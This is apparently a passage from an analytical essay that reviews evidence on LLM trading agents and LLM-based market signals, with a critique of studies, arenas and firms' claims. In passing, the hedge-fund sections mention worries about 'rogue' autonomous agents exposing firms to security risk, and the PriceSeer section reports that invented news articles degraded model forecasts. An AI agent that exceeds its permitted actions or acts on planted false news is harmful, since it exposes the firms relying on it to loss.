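|---|---|---|
| Trades that made money | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Trades that bet on a rising price | 78% | 60% |

The human traders came from a leaderboard, so their results were probably better than a typical trader's, and the agents made only 353 trades in those four days. The longer record, from 8 June to 26 July, is more convincing. The fleet lost $217,000 over that period and would have lost $148,000 without fees, so fees account for only about a third of the loss. Real accounts would probably have done worse, because the simulated ones paid no slippage and the simulator was slow to close losing positions.

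Much of the loss came from poor risk control. Median leverage was five times in both calm and volatile markets. The median return was −10.6 bp for the sixth of positions held in the calmest markets and −98.2 bp for the sixth held in the most volatile. Barton and colleagues calculated that a fixed rule of closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have added 39 bp per position. But none of the 16 exit rules they tried would have made the fleet profitable, so better risk control would not have given it an edge.

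To test whether a more capable model would do better, they replayed 416 recorded situations with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen3.7 models. On average, all three fell short of the best achievable trade by 263 to 264 bp. Fable's answers cost $203.61 and Qwen3.7-Plus's cost $8.25. The situations came from only seven days, too few to rule out a modest difference between the models.

DX Research Group had an incentive to report profits, so its account of the losses is credible. It also makes the software that surrounds these models, so it has an interest in advising builders to improve that software before changing the model. Neither fleet was compared with a conventional model. The results are evidence that these agents lacked an edge, but they don't show that older methods would have had one in the same markets.

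### The Spanish regulator's test

Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, published the most favourable live results. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 large companies in Spain's IBEX-35 index at the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026. They used whichever version of each service was current, and calculated the return from buying the five stocks with the highest scores and shorting the five with the lowest.

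With the simplest prompt, the LLM only had to say which stocks would beat the market. The second prompt gave it a scoring formula with 12 components and fixed weights. In the third version, a person checked the formula's results and told the LLM to correct its mistakes. The table shows averages over the four services.

| Prompt | Monthly return above the index | t-statistic | Stocks called correctly |
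|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 0.2 | 55.4% |
| Scoring formula | 2.24% | 2.2 | 57.9% |
| Formula with human corrections | 3.04% | 2.5 | 57.1% |

The method includes no trading costs. At 10 bp per purchase or sale, replacing every position each month would cost at most 0.4%. That would eliminate the gain from the simple question but leave most of the gains from the other two.

The choice of benchmark is a bigger problem. A long–short portfolio has little exposure to the market, so subtracting the index's return does not isolate its alpha. In a month when the index fell 5%, a portfolio that earned nothing would show an excess return of 5%. When the index rises, the same subtraction understates the portfolio's performance.

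It is also unclear how much the LLMs contributed. Nine of the formula's 12 ingredients, which carry 79% of the weight, are numbers such as the price-earnings ratio, debt and recent price momentum. A spreadsheet can calculate these, probably more accurately than an LLM. The LLMs sometimes treated a low price-earnings ratio as a bad sign, and one used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a different company, instead of those of Amadeus IT Group. The natural comparison would have been the same formula run in a spreadsheet, though a ridge regression on the same numbers would have been harder to beat.

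Human corrections could have reintroduced some look-ahead bias. Reviewers were supposed to correct the scores using only information from before the month began, but they sometimes kept checking after the first trading day, and by then they could have seen which stocks were rising. There is no sign that they used this knowledge deliberately, but it could have affected which mistakes they noticed.

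Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also report that company filings improved the LLMs' accuracy, raising the share of stocks called correctly across all prompts from 56.8% to 57.9%. But the monthly excess return fell from 2.2% to 1.7% with the formula, and from 3.0% to 2.0% with human corrections. The returns look better without DeepSeek, which often failed to read long attachments, but leaving out a poor performer after seeing its results weakens that evidence.

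The CNMV has no trading product to sell, although it publishes the filings that the study recommends. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk urge caution about their ten monthly observations, which show at most that a structured score filled in by an LLM did well in one market over that period.

### One round of forecasts and the public arenas

*PriceSeer* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers more companies over a much shorter time. It gave six LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about a year of prices for 110 US stocks, ending in early November 2025. The models then forecast each stock's closing price 3, 5 and 10 trading days later. On average, they got the direction right 60% of the time at 3 days, 53% at 5 days and 51% at 10 days.

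Liang and colleagues are too optimistic in seeing potential for "substantial profits" in these figures. All the forecasts started from the same date. If most stocks rose over the next three days, a model that usually predicts rises would score well even if it couldn't distinguish stocks that would rise from those that would fall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best three-day score, at 70%, but scored only 46% at ten days. The study doesn't compare the models with a conventional forecaster. Even a rule that every price stays the same would have helped readers judge the size of the errors.

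Adding real news articles reduced the average three-day error from 2.35% to 2.15% but raised the ten-day error from 4.82% to 5.56%, which fits the earlier evidence that headlines lose their value quickly. Invented articles raised the three-day error to 2.45%, so a trader whose model reads the open web would have to filter them out.

Public arenas run for longer and rank LLMs by profit. The best known is Alpha Arena, launched by Nof1 in 2025, which gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Hyperliquid. Liang and colleagues also mention LiveTradeBench and AI-Trader, two 2025 arenas that cover the stock market. They object that such rankings leave it unclear why decisions were good or bad. Barton and colleagues say Alpha Arena publishes profits without enough detail to explain them.

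Luck alone can put one model far ahead of the others. Suppose six models have no skill and their monthly returns vary independently with a standard deviation of 20%, which is plausible for trading crypto with borrowed money. In a typical month, the best of the six will beat the average by about 25 percentage points. Small differences in timing can also change the ranking. Barton and colleagues ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, and in one case, one agent gained $21 while the other lost $88.

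Traders could learn more about an LLM's added edge from an arena that included a few conventional models with the same capital, assets and fees. The arena would also need to run several copies of each LLM and set the rule for ending the contest in advance.

### News signals at Quoniam and elsewhere

Quoniam, a German asset manager, traded on the tone of news before it added an LLM. Lipsky (2026) reports in *How Quoniam boosted its sentiment strategy by adding an LLM* that the upgraded system scores the forward-looking parts of articles, which carry more information. If an article says that a carmaker's sales fell last quarter but that it has just won a large order, a word list would average the bad and good news into a neutral score. An LLM can ignore the old sales figure, which the price probably already reflects, and score the order.

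The firm applies LLMs to more than 1.5 million articles a day and trades stock index futures, bonds and currencies on the results, according to The DESK's *This Week from Trader TV*. Reading that many articles would cost about $770 a day at the average rate Chen and Wang paid for small commercial models, and about $31,000 a day at the frontier prices assumed earlier. A firm of ordinary size would therefore probably use small models for most of the reading.

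*AI and quant investing* (Stroh, 2025) gives figures for another of Quoniam's uses of LLMs. In a historical test covering January 2011 to April 2025, the firm used LLMs to read central banks' speeches, minutes and press conferences, then turned the results into positions in six countries' government bond futures.

| Strategy | Annual return | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional machine learning | 2.7% | 0.59 |
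| LLM | 4.4% | 0.82 |
| Both combined | 5.0% | 1.0 |

The last row is the most useful because it comes close to testing whether an LLM adds anything to a conventional model. Combining two uncorrelated strategies with these ratios would give at most √(0.59² + 0.82²), or 1.01. The actual combination achieved almost exactly that, so the two strategies' returns must have been nearly uncorrelated. The LLM's addition to the conventional model therefore has an IR of about 0.8, which gives a t-statistic of about 3 over 14 years.

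That would be a substantial edge if it were real, but the test covers years that the LLMs' training data probably described. Central banks' changes of course, and the bond moves that followed, are among the best-documented subjects in finance. An LLM trained on accounts of the 2022 rate rises could easily rate a 2021 speech as more hawkish than investors did at the time. Stroh also doesn't say which LLMs the firm used or whether the returns are after trading costs. He is Quoniam's head of research, and the firm earns fees from clients who believe that its methods work.

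Stroh is more reserved about machine learning in general and calls the improvements "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Quoniam's researchers can be cautious about news as well. In *Trading Macro Narratives*, Taibi, Gross-Klussmann and Osterrieder (2026), two of whom work at Quoniam, find that the tone of news about recurring economic stories may help to predict which industries do best the following week. They describe this as in-sample evidence over 21 years, meaning they judged the signal on the same data they used to develop it.

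Permutable, a company that sells news signals, reports that its "fully audited" commodity strategy gained 20.6% trading real money from October 2024 to November 2025, with a volatility of 7.3% and a Sharpe ratio of 2.85. That ratio is roughly the return divided by the volatility, so it seems not to subtract the interest that cash would have earned. Subtracting 4% from the return for Treasury bill interest would lower the ratio to about 2.3.

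A ratio of 2.3 would still be good for a single year. But a vendor has more reason to publish a good year than a bad one, and some of the gain may have come from rising commodity prices. Permutable attributes the result to its sentiment signals, which could be produced without an LLM, and there is no figure for how a cheaper text method would have performed on the same trades.

People with nothing to sell can report disappointing results more freely. Johnsen's *How We Tried to Teach Claude to Read Like an Analyst* describes six months of scoring daily news with FinBERT, Claude and a mixture of the two. The signal was faint, appeared only in the most extreme scores and lasted about a day. It would be difficult to profit from because a portfolio would have to trade so often to use it.

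### Faster research at large hedge funds

The largest firms mostly talk about saving time. In October 2026, executives of three big hedge fund managers spoke at a Bloomberg conference in New York. According to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, which summarises a Business Insider report, some investment teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that do research on their own. Bridgewater is extending its AI laboratory's work to the rest of the firm.

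None of the claims Hedgeweek reports is about higher returns. Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams, which study individual companies, to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but doesn't want AI to form the investment case for them. Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned of "cognitive surrender", his term for staff depending too heavily on AI output.

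These speakers have reasons both to overstate and to understate what AI can do. A hedge fund wants clients and job applicants to think that it is ahead in AI. It also charges high fees for its staff's judgement, so its executives are unlikely to announce that a rented model can replace them. Their warnings about security seem more straightforward, because the speakers are admitting a weakness. Aaron Linksy of Bridgewater said that the problem of keeping autonomous agents from exposing the firm to security or operational risks is still unsolved.

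Robinson (2026), in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*, reports similar uses from another New York conference that month. Citadel Securities, a market maker separate from the Citadel hedge fund, uses AI to flag internal projects that may run into trouble. Bridgewater uses it to suggest research questions. Two Sigma automatically tracks who owns each AI agent and which tools the agent can use. These uses could make a firm more productive without improving its forecasts.

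Robinson's newsletter has also covered a claim closer to trading, that an AI system at the hedge fund Balyasny judged the chances of merger deals better than the market did. A trader could profit from such an advantage if it were large enough to cover the cost of the trades.

Language models have become better at mathematics, which makes the claims about research more plausible than they were a few years ago. Mannix (2026), in *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants*, attributes the models' new usefulness in research to this progress. Stroh says that coding assistants save analysts hours of writing and debugging code, letting them concentrate on designing a model and interpreting its results.

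Faster research can raise returns indirectly. If it doubled the number of independent signals a firm trades, and the new ones were as accurate as the old, the firm's IR would rise by 41% under Grinold's law (√2 ≈ 1.41). If most of the new signals were variations on the old ones, the gain would be close to zero, and testing more signals would produce more backtests that look good by chance.

St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that traders don't expect agents to take over soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Their jobs are at stake, so their opinion is weak evidence about what agents can do, but they know which parts of the work are done by phone.

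### When many traders use the same model

Any edge from a public model is open to every competitor who can pay for the model. *The wittiest quant describes how AI is changing his job* (Davies, 2026) explains the general problem, which traders call crowding. Systematic investors apply similar mathematics to the same data, so they tend to buy the same stocks. If something goes wrong and they all sell at once, there are too few buyers and they lose much more than they expected.

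Crowding reduces profits even without a panic. The square-root formula in Wang's benchmark gives a market impact of 20 bp for a fund that buys 1% of the day's volume in a stock with 2% daily volatility. If 25 funds act on the same LLM score and each buys 1%, their combined 25% of volume raises the impact to 100 bp (2% × √0.25). A signal worth 60 bp would be profitable for one fund trading alone but would lose money if all 25 traded on it.

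Competition also shortens the time a signal stays useful. A fund that needs ten minutes to act keeps 89% of the gain if prices take an hour to absorb half the news. If other traders' models cut that time to one minute, the fund keeps 0.1%. Consistent with this, Lopez-Lira and Tang's strategy of trading on news headlines earned less as more investors adopted LLMs.

The memecoin vaults show how strong the effect can be when every agent runs on the same model. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token, FEET, within an hour. Over the three weeks, the average overlap between two vaults' holdings rose from 0.30 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 means identical holdings. Some overlap was inevitable with only 12 tokens available, and human memecoin traders also follow one another. QuantPedia describes a similar failure in the GPT-4o experiment with 100 investor personas, whose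 choices were too alike to count as independent opinions.

A shared model may matter less than shared inputs, though. The second fleet's prompts listed nine assets that had recently moved or traded heavily. The agents took 46.5% of their positions in those assets, compared with the 8.9% expected from random picks. They chose the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was not. Yet when Barton and colleagues gave the Qwen3.7 models the same situation three times, the models' choice of trade changed in 90% to 95% of cases. Two firms that use the same LLM on different data might therefore crowd into the same trades less than two that use different LLMs on the same news feed.

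Balyasny's head of quantitative research, Giuseppe Paleologo, has used OpenAI's Sol and Astra models to work on crowding, according to Davies. This may help a firm see which of its positions are dangerous, but it doesn't stop competitors from using the same models.

A trading edge lasts longer when it depends on something competitors can't rent, and private data is the clearest example. If only one firm knows how many lorries leave a company's warehouses, it can analyse the figures with an LLM or a ridge regression, and rivals with the same software can't do the same without the data. A firm's own trading records are another source of private data. DX Research Group fine-tuned a model on 41,203 decisions from its agents, which lowered the error score on its internal test from 119 to 96. This is an early result, and the group does not claim that the new model makes money.

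A signal that loses money at higher trading costs can be profitable for a firm with lower ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's tone scores broke even at a cost of 2.7 bp per purchase or sale, so they would have made a little money for a firm that can trade for 2 bp.

A large fund spreads the same computing bill over more money, so research costs it proportionally less. But it is at a disadvantage when trading small companies, because its large orders move their share prices. Text seems to predict small stocks best, so a small fund may be able to use signals that a large one cannot.

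### What secrecy hides

A firm that found a large edge with an LLM would have good reason to keep quiet, because competitors could copy the method and trade the profit away. It might even describe its use of AI as a way to save time. A firm whose LLM strategy failed would also keep quiet, to avoid embarrassment and to let its rivals waste money on the same idea. Silence is therefore weak evidence of either outcome.

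The results that become public are a biased sample. If 200 firms each ran a worthless strategy for a year, about five would have a t-statistic above 2 by luck, and those five would be the most likely to appear in sales material. Academic studies have a different bias. They rely on data and models that researchers can get and are allowed to share, so they can miss an edge that depends on expensive data feeds or a firm's own records.

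Audited fund returns would solve only part of this, because an audit can confirm that a fund earned 15% but not how much of that came from the LLM, the older models, the traders or the market. Better evidence would come from a firm that ran its old and new systems side by side and had an outsider record both sets of positions before the market opened. Quoniam's sentiment strategy would suit such a test, because a version without the LLM already exists. But if the LLM added as much as it did in the central-bank backtest, the difference would take about six years to reach a t-statistic of 2, and by then the firm would probably have replaced the LLM several times.
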